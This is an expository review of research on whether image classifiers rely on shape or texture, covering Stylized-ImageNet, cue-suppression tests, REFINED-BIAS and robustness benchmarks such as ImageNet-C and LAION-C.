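To find out whether a network could learn to prefer shape, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. They used a faster form of style transfer, which changes the mean m and the standard deviation s of each filter's responses:

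new response = s(painting) × [response − m(photograph)] / s(photograph) + m(painting)

A second network turns the new responses back into a picture. In a picture of a lemur, the outline survives, but the fur becomes brushstrokes unrelated to the class. Using a different algorithm from the one that made the cue-conflict pictures also reduces the risk that a network learns quirks specific to the test.

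Training ResNet-50 on these pictures raised its shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent, so the network's design does not force it to prefer texture. The next table gives clean accuracy and the Corruption Errors on ImageNet-C; lower errors are better.

| Training pictures | Clean top-1 accuracy (%) | mCE | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Zoom blur | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1 | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 79.9 | 71.4 |
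| Stylized only | 60.2 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 | 90.9 | 63.6 |
| Both | 74.6 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 80.5 | 66.4 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 | 79.7 | 67.6 |

Training on both kinds of picture lowered the mCE by 7.4 points and helped with 13 of the 15 corruptions, although the training included none of them. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the gain to greater reliance on shape, which noise, rain and snow disturb less than they disturb texture.

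The second row complicates this explanation, because the network trained only on stylized pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent but a slightly worse mCE than the ordinary network. This is partly because its accuracy on clean photographs was low. Converting the Corruption Errors back into accuracies shows that it kept about 61 per cent of its clean accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with 38 per cent for the ordinary network. Under defocus blur it kept only 45 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the ordinary network.

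Joint training also gave the network twice as many pictures and far more variety in colour and surface. Varied training alone can improve results on ImageNet-C, as it did with AugMix, so this experiment can't show whether the gain came from shape bias or from the variety.

### Colour distortion, blur and noise in training

Hermann and colleagues raised shape bias without paintings, using ordinary image edits during training, each applied to a random half of the pictures. When each edit was used alone, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 per cent to 25.2 with Gaussian blur, 25.8 with colour distortion and 30.7 with Gaussian noise. It rose only to 21.4 with cutout, which covers part of the picture with a flat patch and so resembles constant fill.

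They then combined the edits and changed the cropping. Standard training cuts out a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area, and enlarges it. Such a crop may show fur but no complete dog, which makes texture a more dependable cue than shape. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to training | Shape bias (%) | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
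|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| Edits on 75% of pictures | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Three times as much training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

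Here the share of shape answers more than tripled, so shape bias did not rise only because the network gave fewer texture answers. The network also became better at classifying hand-drawn sketches, which have little texture, but most of that gain came with colour distortion, the first change. The changes in the last two rows raised shape bias by 13.5 points without improving accuracy on sketches, while accuracy on photographs kept falling.

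These results offer another explanation for the link between shape bias and robustness. Training with noise makes a network more resistant to noise directly, as Rusak and colleagues found, and it also raises shape bias. Shape bias and robustness can therefore rise together even if neither causes the other.

Hermann and colleagues also tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on large letters made up of small copies of another letter, with either the large letter or the small one as the correct answer. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with a local form of attention lowered shape bias only slightly, from 23.2 to 20.2 per cent. Shape bias appears to depend more on the training pictures than on the architecture.

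### Separating shape bias from painting styles

Mummadi and colleagues tried to raise shape bias without adding variety in style. They used an edge detector to turn photographs into black-and-white line drawings, called edge maps, which keep contours and remove texture. They first trained ResNet-18 networks on edge maps, stylized pictures or mixtures of the two, using 20 ImageNet classes. In a second stage, the networks in every row except the first trained on ordinary photographs alongside these pictures. All the networks reached about 87 per cent accuracy on clean photographs, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the results.

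The first two columns of numbers are counts from the 100 cue-conflict pictures, and shape bias is calculated from these counts. The last column is average accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 50 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 64 | 94 | 77.6 |
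| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 39 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 39 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 33 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 65 | 63 | 79.0 |

Training with edge maps raised shape bias from 22 to 75 per cent, but accuracy on corrupted pictures fell by 2.7 points. The network trained with blended pictures was the most accurate on corrupted pictures, although it had the lowest shape bias of the five specially trained networks. Adding painting styles to the edge maps raised accuracy by almost 10 points. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from varying the style of pictures that still resemble photographs, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

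They compare networks by the number of shape answers, which ranks the network trained on edge maps above the one trained on stylized photographs. The usual ratio reverses that order because the stylized network gave almost no texture answers. A different test supports their ranking. They cut photographs into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the shape and leaves most of the texture. In a version of the experiment with an extra step to discourage the use of texture, the edge-map network classified 28.4 per cent of the shuffled pictures correctly and the stylized network 35.6 per cent. The edge-map network therefore seems to depend more on the arrangement of parts. By either measure, the network with the most shape bias is not the most robust.

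The pattern held in several other networks, including ResNet-50. On a larger set of 200 classes, edge maps followed by stylized photographs produced more shape answers than stylized photographs alone, but lower accuracy on corrupted images (47.7 per cent compared with 52.4).

The experiment does not show that shape is useless against corruption, because thin black-and-white lines are only one way to teach shape. A network that learns to look for sharp lines may be vulnerable when blur softens them or noise breaks them up. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) found a similar mixture of gains and losses in *The Shape of Events*. They trained a ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so captures edges well. The ResNet's shape bias rose substantially. Compared with an ordinary network, it kept more of its accuracy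 under strong JPEG compression but less under strong pixelation, which disrupts edges.

Both groups also found that ordinary networks contain more information about shape than their answers suggest. Hermann and colleagues left a trained ResNet-50 unchanged and fitted a simple classifier to the output of its last convolutional block. From that output for cue-conflict pictures, the classifier identified the shape 66.2 per cent of the time and the texture 80.9 per cent, against 6.25 per cent by chance. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape was easier to identify than texture.

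Mummadi and colleagues kept the filters of an ordinary network fixed and retrained only the scale and offset that its normalisation layers apply to the filters' responses. Retraining these on blurred pictures raised accuracy under Gaussian blur from 43.0 to 77.3 per cent. Retraining them on stylized pictures raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. A network can therefore prefer texture even when it has features for shape, because it gives those features less weight.

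### Textures without objects

Texture alone can be enough for a network to classify a picture confidently. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) ran ResNet-50 on 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 kinds of texture, such as "woven", "striped" and "honeycombed". The network classified more than 25,000 of them as objects with over 96 per cent confidence.

That is about 7 per cent of the collection, so most textures did not produce such high confidence. The network also had no "none of these" output, although it could have spread its confidence over many classes. The result shows that texture alone is sometimes sufficient, but not that a network fails to use shape when shape is present.

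Many of ResNet-50's answers make sense. It associated waffled textures with "waffle iron", knitted ones with "cardigan", and grids with "window screen" and "crossword puzzle". The association with grids may help explain why ResNet-50 so often answered "crossword puzzle" or "maze" when Jain and colleagues blacked out scattered squares, which form a grid-like texture.

Hoak and colleagues also report that networks were up to 67 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet photographs with the usual texture for their class than on photographs with another texture. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they identified each photograph's texture from the network's own output. If a network mistakes a dog for a window screen, its output resembles the output for grids, so the method will tend to report a grid texture. The mistake will look like an effect of texture whatever its cause. When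 people chose among four textures for each photograph, they agreed with the method 61 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance.

### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how far a network can get without seeing how the parts of an object fit together. Their BagNets are modified ResNet-50 networks that examine small, overlapping patches separately. Each patch produces evidence for every class, and the network averages it:

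score(k) = average over patches of [evidence for class k in the patch]

A BagNet averages the evidence from image patches regardless of where they are, so five unconnected wheels could be stronger evidence for a bicycle than one complete bicycle.

A BagNet using patches of 17 × 17 pixels, each about 0.6 per cent of the picture, reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5 per cent, similar to AlexNet's. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels it reached 87.6 per cent, compared with 92.9 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Much of ImageNet can therefore be solved from local detail alone, so training on it does little to make a network learn overall shape. On Stylized-ImageNet, however, Geirhos and colleagues found that the top-5 accuracy of a BagNet with 9-pixel patches fell to 10.0 per cent, from 70.0 on ordinary ImageNet.

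Ordinary networks differ in how closely they resemble BagNets. Brendel and Bethge covered patches with their average colour, one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, the separate effects on the score add up exactly to the combined effect if the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks combined distant parts of the picture more. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent when an algorithm scrambled photographs into textures. The algorithm preserves statistics of a network's filter responses, which may have made the test easier for VGG-16.

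However, local detail can include small shapes as well as texture. A patch 33 pixels wide can contain an eye or a beak. BagNets often identified flamingos by their beaks and tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it up. A BagNet's success therefore doesn't show that surface patterns like fur are enough to classify an image.

### Why blur cannot identify the cue

Blur weakens fine contours as much as surface patterns of the same size. A blurred photo of a cat loses the fur pattern along with the whiskers, the edges of the eyes and the sharp tips of the ears. If the classifier's answer then changes to "toy poodle", it may have been using the texture, these fine contours or both.

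The network trained only on stylized pictures depends less on texture than the ordinary network, but it did worse under defocus blur. If blur harmed classifiers mainly by removing texture, it should have done better. Geirhos and colleagues found the same with their own blurred pictures. They suggest that the network relied on sharp edges and that the paintings had given its training pictures too much fine detail. Mummadi and colleagues' edge-map network was barely better than the ordinary network under Gaussian blur, with an accuracy of 44.5 per cent compared with 43.0.

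Some evidence fits Dodge and Karam's conjecture. When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with blur, its texture answers fell from 48.4 to 41.7 per cent and its shape answers rose from 11.7 to 14.1 per cent, so blur seems to make texture the less useful cue. But this result concerns what a network learns from blurred pictures, whereas Dodge and Karam tested networks trained on ordinary photographs. Those networks' errors under blur could come from relying on texture, on fine contours or on sharpness in general.

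## Tests that weaken texture, shape or colour one at a time

Cue-conflict pictures show which cue a network follows when shape and texture point to different classes. Ordinary photographs rarely contain such a conflict, because a cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat. Researchers have weakened one cue at a time in them and measured the loss of accuracy to find out how much a network relies on each cue.

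### Preferring a cue and relying on it

Suppose a classifier scores each class by adding up evidence. A cat's shape adds 4 points to the score for "cat" and its fur adds 5. An elephant's shape and skin texture add the same amounts to the score for "elephant", and no other class scores more than 2.

| Picture | Cat score | Elephant score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat shape with elephant skin | 4 | 5 | elephant |
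| Ordinary cat | 9 | 0 | cat |
| Ordinary cat without its texture | 4 | 0 | cat |
| Ordinary cat without its shape | 5 | 0 | cat |

This classifier prefers texture, so its shape bias on conflict pictures would be zero. But it doesn't rely on texture, because removing the texture from an ordinary cat picture doesn't change its answer. If another class scored 6, removing either cue would cause a mistake. Preference depends only on which cue is stronger, while reliance depends on how much evidence remains and how close the competing classes are.

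Preference also varies with the amount of each cue in the picture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) removed the texture outside the object in the original cue-conflict pictures. This raised the shape bias of the same ResNet-50 from 21.4 to 66.3 per cent. The share of answers that matched either cue hardly changed, so shape answers rose from about 14 to 44 per cent of all pictures. The network may have responded to the smaller area of texture, the clearer outline, or both.

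### Four edits to 800 photographs

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also object that the cue-conflict textures cover the background. They add that these textures carry colours and pieces of contour, and that people answered by clicking on icons, which may have steered them towards shape. Their own test uses no conflicting cues. They edited ordinary photographs in four ways:

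| Cue weakened | Edit | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Global shape | Cut the picture into squares and shuffle them | 3 × 3 grid, squares about 75 pixels wide |
| Local shape | The same | 6 × 6 grid, squares about 37 pixels wide |
| Texture | Bilateral filter | 12-pixel window |
| Colour | Convert to greyscale | – |

Global shape here means the outline of the whole object, and local shape means the form of its parts. A bilateral filter is a blur that spares strong edges. It works like Gaussian blur, but gives a neighbour less weight if its colour is very different:

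weight = exp(−d² / 2σₛ²) × exp(−c² / 2σ_c²)

Here d is the distance in pixels and c is the difference in colour. With the study's settings, σₛ = 75 and σ_c = 170, distance hardly matters inside the small window. A neighbour that differs by 30 levels counts 98 per cent as much as one of the same colour, and one that differs by 200 levels counts half as much. The filter therefore smooths faint fur more than a sharp outline, but it also preserves high-contrast textures such as a zebra's stripes.

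The researchers chose 50 validation photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose a category name from a list or pressed a "not clear" button. Each person saw only one version of a picture.

For the networks, Burgert and colleagues added up the confidences within each category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total exceeded 0.5. If that total falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the answer counts as an error even if the right category still ranks first. The next table gives the share of the original accuracy that people and some of the 12 networks kept.

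| Who or what classified the pictures | Global shape weakened (%) | Local shape weakened (%) | Texture weakened (%) | Colour weakened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
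| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, transformer version | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling small squares lowered performance by far the most, both for every network and for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The 0.5 threshold doesn't explain the pattern. When they used the highest-scoring category instead, the figure for the basic ResNet-50 on small shuffled squares rose only from 27.6 to 36.1 per cent.

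They repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Average retained accuracy was 24 per cent with local shape weakened and 62 per cent with texture weakened, and 88 per cent of classes lost more accuracy when local shape was weakened. Exceptions included corn, zebra and stone wall, which have distinctive surfaces. Weakening texture reduced accuracy more here than in the test with 16 categories, perhaps because fur helps to tell one breed of dog from another but matters less for recognising a dog. The 800 photographs in the 16-category test were also unusually easy for a ResNet-50.

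### Newer training and shuffled squares

The two ResNet-50 rows show the same architecture trained in two ways. The newer training more than doubled the accuracy retained on small shuffled squares, so heavy reliance on local shape depends partly on training. ViT, the standard vision transformer, did about as well as the ResNet-50 with newer training. CLIP's results were closest to people's, which Burgert and colleagues tentatively attribute to its training on pictures with captions.

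The training may instead have made the networks familiar with the edit. Several newer methods use CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, creating straight borders like those between shuffled squares. The eight networks that the study lists as trained with CutMix retained 44 to 76 per cent, while the four listed as trained without it retained 22 to 42 per cent. The researchers compiled the list from several sources and warn that it may not be exact. The networks also differ in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that similarity between training edits and test edits may have affected the results.

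*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether simple classifiers could use a transformer's internal responses to separate an object from its background. For several recent models, randomising the textures did not affect performance, so shape was sufficient for this task. The models may still use texture to name the object.

### Medical and satellite pictures

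The project began as an attempt to compare models for everyday photographs with models for satellite pictures, according to *Rethinking how models "see"*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study. Cue-conflict pictures did not suit this comparison because they show only everyday objects, while the four edits work on any picture.

Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five medical and five satellite or aerial collections. The number of classes varied, so they adjusted the accuracies for guessing:

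relative accuracy = (accuracy after the edit − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

If accuracy on a two-class task falls from 90 to 70 per cent, subtracting the 50 per cent expected from guessing gives a relative accuracy of 20 / 40 = 0.5. Without that correction it would be 70 / 90 = 0.78, which would understate how close the network had come to guessing.

Converting images to greyscale lowered accuracy substantially in most of the medical collections, where colour can help with diagnosis, but had no effect on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Texture mattered for pictures of tissue and blood cells but much less for retinas and skin. In the satellite and aerial collections, weakening texture lowered accuracy substantially, while shuffling squares did less harm than it did with everyday photographs. This makes sense because fields and housing estates are repeated patterns without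 a single outline. Pretraining on ImageNet reduced the reliance on texture and colour in these collections, but the overall pattern remained.

### Traces of the cue and damage to other cues

None of these edits removes one cue completely and leaves the others intact. Burgert and colleagues measured this on 800 ImageNet photographs. Their texture score combines contrast within small windows and the share of the picture's energy at high frequencies. Their shape score compares edges before and after the edit, position by position. A score of 1 means no loss.

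| Edit | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Shuffled squares, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The bilateral filter left about half of the texture score, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape score. Shuffling may therefore have done more harm simply because it was the stronger edit. The scores aren't enough to confirm this, because they use different units and the shape score depends on exact positions.

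Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied the 2-pixel-wide strips along the borders of the shuffled squares onto the unshuffled picture. The table shows the accuracy retained with only these strips added and with full shuffling.

| Network | Lines only, 4 × 4 (%) | Shuffled, 4 × 4 (%) | Lines only, 8 × 8 (%) | Shuffled, 8 × 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
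| ResNet-50, basic training | 80.9 | 54.8 | 54.0 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 87.0 | 83.7 | 55.4 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95.7 | 85.9 | 91.1 | 34.7 |

Burgert and colleagues answer that the lines alone don't explain the losses, which is true in every row. But the lines matter a great deal for ResNet-50. If the two kinds of harm simply add up, the lines account for about half of the basic network's loss on the 8 × 8 grid and two thirds of the newly trained one's. Some of that harm is damage to shape, because the lines interrupt contours. The basic network still lost another 47 points from moving the squares, compared with about 20 from the bilateral filter.

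Two other studies found limits to shuffling. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) rejected it as a way to isolate texture because shuffled pictures were almost trivial for some architectures and very hard for others. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), ordinary and adversarially trained networks had similar accuracy on pictures cut into an 8 × 8 grid, although coarser grids revealed differences between them. The study attributes the similar accuracy to severe loss of information, so a very strong edit can hide differences in what networks rely on.

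Burgert and colleagues accept that their edits leave traces and can introduce artefacts. They also tried a second edit for each cue, such as rotating the squares in place or using Gaussian blur, and got mostly similar results. The side effects of one edit are therefore less likely to explain all the results, although rotating the squares also creates false borders.

### Clearer pictures of shape and texture

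Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, built a test called REFINED-BIAS, in which each picture contains only one cue. For shape, they isolated the object, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours as white lines on black. For texture, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them without leaving a visible grid. The set has 6,000 pictures in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, have a distinctive texture.

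The researchers asked 66 people to classify these pictures and 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original cue-conflict pictures. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Pictures | Cue | Correct answers (%) | Agreement, κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFINED-BIAS | Shape | 99 | 0.98 |
| REFINED-BIAS | Texture | 87 | 0.79 |
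| Cue conflict | Shape | 78 | 0.73 |
| Cue conflict | Texture | 42 | 0.29 |

A kappa of 0.29 means two people name the same texture only about a third of the time, if people use all 16 cue-conflict categories equally often. Many of the original textures were therefore unclear to people, which weakens the 2018 comparison between people and networks. However, Kim and colleagues chose categories with distinctive textures, whereas the older set includes cars and boats, whose surfaces are often plain metal. The better agreement therefore reflects the choice of categories as well as the method of making the pictures.

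Kim and colleagues measure sensitivity to each cue separately as the average of 1 / rank, where rank is the correct class's position among all the network's classes. If the correct class comes first, second and tenth for three pictures, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of texture and shape sensitivity. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures, so the strong preference for texture disappeared.

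The separate scores also show that shape bias can be misleading. One ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training had a shape bias of 0.74 on the cue-conflict pictures, far higher than the ordinary network's, yet it recognised shapes less well, with a shape sensitivity of 0.43 compared with 0.56. BagNets provide a check on the method because they can't combine distant parts of a picture. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture.

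Kim and colleagues also applied the 2025 suppression test to networks whose training should encourage the use of shape. The test did not consistently show the expected shift towards shape, whereas REFINED-BIAS did. This is only moderate evidence against the suppression test, because it assumes the training worked as intended. The two tests also measure different things. REFINED-BIAS tests whether a network can recognise a cue on its own, while suppression tests whether the network can classify images without it. The invented cat classifier would pass both tests for both cues.

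### Matching the edits by the damage they do

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (July 2026), Jiang, Luo and colleagues tried to correct for edits of unequal strength. They point out that shifting a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the 2025 shape score, although the object stays just as easy to recognise. Their alternative measures how well the categories can still be told apart after an edit.

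They first describe each picture by the strength of its patterns at several scales and positions, using a fixed formula instead of a neural network. From the clean pictures they calculate the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories. They then compare two kinds of spread:

J = spread between the category averages / spread within the categories

The Semantic Degradation Index, or SDI, is the share of this separation that an edit destroys:

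SDI = 1 − J(edited) / J(clean)

If J is 4 for clean pictures and 3 after a blur, the SDI is 0.25. The researchers can then compare this blur with a shape edit that also has an SDI of about 0.25, instead of guessing which settings are equally strong.

Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to weaken texture. For shape, they replaced shuffling with grid distortion, which bends the picture smoothly and creates no false borders. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the 2025 conclusion.

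The calibration is not the main reason for the reversal, however. Before matching the edits by SDI, the researchers tested one setting of each, including a blur of σ = 2:

| Network | Accuracy retained under blur (%) | Accuracy retained under distortion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1 | 72.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4 | 74.5 |
| EfficientNet | 75.5 | 72.7 |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5 | 70.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0 | 72.1 |

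Before calibration, blur already did more harm than grid distortion to four of the five networks, so changing the edits produced most of the reversal. Calibration then made EfficientNet match the other four. Grid distortion bends an eye or an ear but usually leaves it in one piece, while shuffling can cut it in two. Replacing shuffling with grid distortion therefore makes a network look less dependent on shape. Gaussian blur damages contours more than the bilateral filter does, so using it instead makes a network look more dependent on texture.

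SDI also depends on the measurements used to calculate it. Jiang and colleagues fitted the separation to 800 clean pictures using up to 512 combined measurements, so some of the separation may come from accidental details of those pictures. An edit that destroys such details would raise the SDI without removing anything useful. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but the researchers limit their conclusion to the edits, networks, pictures and measurements they used. The 2026 result shows that the ranking of shape and texture depends on the choice of edits, but it does not restore the original claim of texture bias.

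In both studies, transformers generally coped better than convolutional networks with basic training. In the 2026 test, the five transformers kept 84 per cent of their accuracy on average under the σ = 2 blur, compared with 68 per cent for the five convolutional networks.

### Reading a drop under blur, noise or fill

The next table applies these distinctions to the three everyday edits.

| Edit | Texture | Local shape | Global shape | Colour | What it adds |
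|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild blur | Strongly weakened | Weakened | Mostly kept | Mixed near edges, otherwise kept | Soft edges |
| Noise | Hidden, faint patterns first | Hidden where contrast is low | Kept until the noise is strong | Speckled, but the average over large areas is kept | Fine grain |
| Constant fill of a region | Removed inside it | Removed inside it | Broken if the fill crosses the outline | Replaced inside it | A flat patch with a hard border |
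| Half-strength fill of the whole picture | Contrast halved | Contrast halved | Contrast halved | Drawn towards the fill colour | Little new structure |

A drop in accuracy under blur doesn't show that the network relied on texture, since even the σ = 2 blur lowered the shape score by a third. The bilateral filter is a better test of texture, and it lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by only a fifth. But the filter only halved the texture score, so the network could rely on texture more than this drop suggests.

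Noise fits the suppression approach least well. Grain raises local contrast and the share of high frequencies, so the texture score would stay at its maximum of 1 even if the grain hid all the fur. A drop under noise can mean that the network needed the hidden detail or that it responded to the grain. Training on noisy images works, which suggests that enough evidence often survives the noise, so the grain itself is probably a large part of the cause.

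When a constant fill covers a region, a drop in performance can show that the region matters only if the patch itself did not cause the drop. Similar results from several fill colours, from blur and from dropping the region's tokens would support the conclusion that the region matters. They would not show which cue the network used there, because a full fill removes texture, shape and colour together.

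If a test weakens only one cue, a classifier that uses that cue may still give the same answer by relying on the others, as with the invented cat classifier. Burgert and colleagues weakened two cues at a time, testing ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 networks on collections of everyday photographs. Accuracy was highest when they left only shape intact, lower with only texture, and close to guessing with only colour. The order of shape and texture could change with gentler shape edits, because these tests used the same bilateral filter and shuffled squares.

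## LAION-C and models trained on web-scale data

ImageNet contains few noisy photographs, so when a network trained on it is tested on noisy ones, its score shows how well it handles something new. Researchers can't assume this of newer models, many of which train on hundreds of millions of web pictures collected with little filtering. These pictures are often blurred, grainy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model was trained on images with the same distortions.

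### Blurred pictures in the training data

LAION is an open collection of captioned web pictures, and one version contains 400 million. When Li and colleagues searched it for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions, they easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. The search doesn't measure how common such pictures are in the collection or how much a model learns from them.

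The researchers also compared whole collections using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This passes two collections through a network, here a vision transformer trained with CLIP, and compares the network's responses:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½]

Here μ is a collection's average response and Σ records how its responses vary together. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C, the researchers' new test set. Web pictures therefore resemble ImageNet-C more than LAION-C, at least as measured by this network's responses. FID also depends on which objects the pictures show and how badly the edits damage them, so the gap of 30 doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone.

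### ImageNet-C scores of newer models

ResNet-50 misclassified about 61 per cent of ImageNet-C's pictures in 2019, and newer models do far better. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a vision model with 7 billion weights that learns from pictures without labels or captions. Its developers compared it with other large models by keeping each network fixed and training only a linear classifier for the ImageNet classes. Lower ImageNet-C scores are better.

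| Model | Learns from | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Pictures | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | Pictures with text | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Pictures with text | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | Pictures | 85.9 | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | Pictures with text | 87.9 | 33.0 |

DINOv3 classified at least 80 per cent of the distorted pictures correctly, whether these scores are plain error rates or mCE values, because a network's mCE is never lower than its average error rate. The distortions therefore added at most 8 percentage points to its clean error of 11.6 per cent.

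Li and colleagues call such results saturated. The evidence is clearest on their version of ImageNet-C, reduced to 16 broad categories, where strong models' scores levelled off. With all 1,000 classes, the benchmark still separates current models. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs but scores more than ten points lower on distorted ones. Size doesn't explain the differences, since Web-DINO also has 7 billion weights and EVA-CLIP has 18 billion. The ranking may partly reflect the models' training data.

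### Six distortions designed to be unfamiliar

Li and colleagues built LAION-C from distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. Each has five levels.

| Distortion | What it does | Mildest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar average colour | Tile size 4 | Tile size 28 |
| Glitched | Shifts rectangles sideways, offsets the colours and adds horizontal lines | 4 rectangles, shifted by 8% of the width | 20 rectangles, shifted by 200% of the width |
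| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, slanted strokes of average colour | 224 columns, 1-pixel steps | 60 columns, 8-pixel steps |
| Geometric shapes | Scatters circles, squares and stars over the picture | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Scatters 16-pixel patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid | By 50 levels | By 150 to 255 levels |

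The paper describes the mosaic setting both as a tile size and as the number of tiles along each side. It is more plausibly the tile size, probably in pixels, because accuracy falls as the setting increases, and larger tiles preserve less of the picture.

Mosaics and stickers add misleading local evidence, so a model has to use the whole picture. Glitches and vertical lines destroy texture. The shapes test whether a model recognises partly hidden objects, and the checkerboard tests whether it can adjust to local lighting. None of the six distortions is plain blur, noise or constant fill, although the shapes, like constant fill, cover parts of the picture.

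The researchers drew 500 ImageNet validation photographs at random for each of 16 categories, such as bird, boat, chair and tool. They checked these by hand and removed unclear ones, such as a photograph showing both a ball and a dog. The final set has 273 photographs per category, or 4,368 in all. Applying six distortions at five levels each gives 131,040 test pictures.

LAION-C's strongest distortion level was set so that either people or ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, could only guess. LAION-C is therefore harder than ImageNet-C partly by design, and lower accuracy on it does not prove that its distortions are less familiar. Even at the mildest level, the shapes hide 62 per cent of the object and the stickers hide 66 per cent. At the strongest level, both hide more than 90 per cent.

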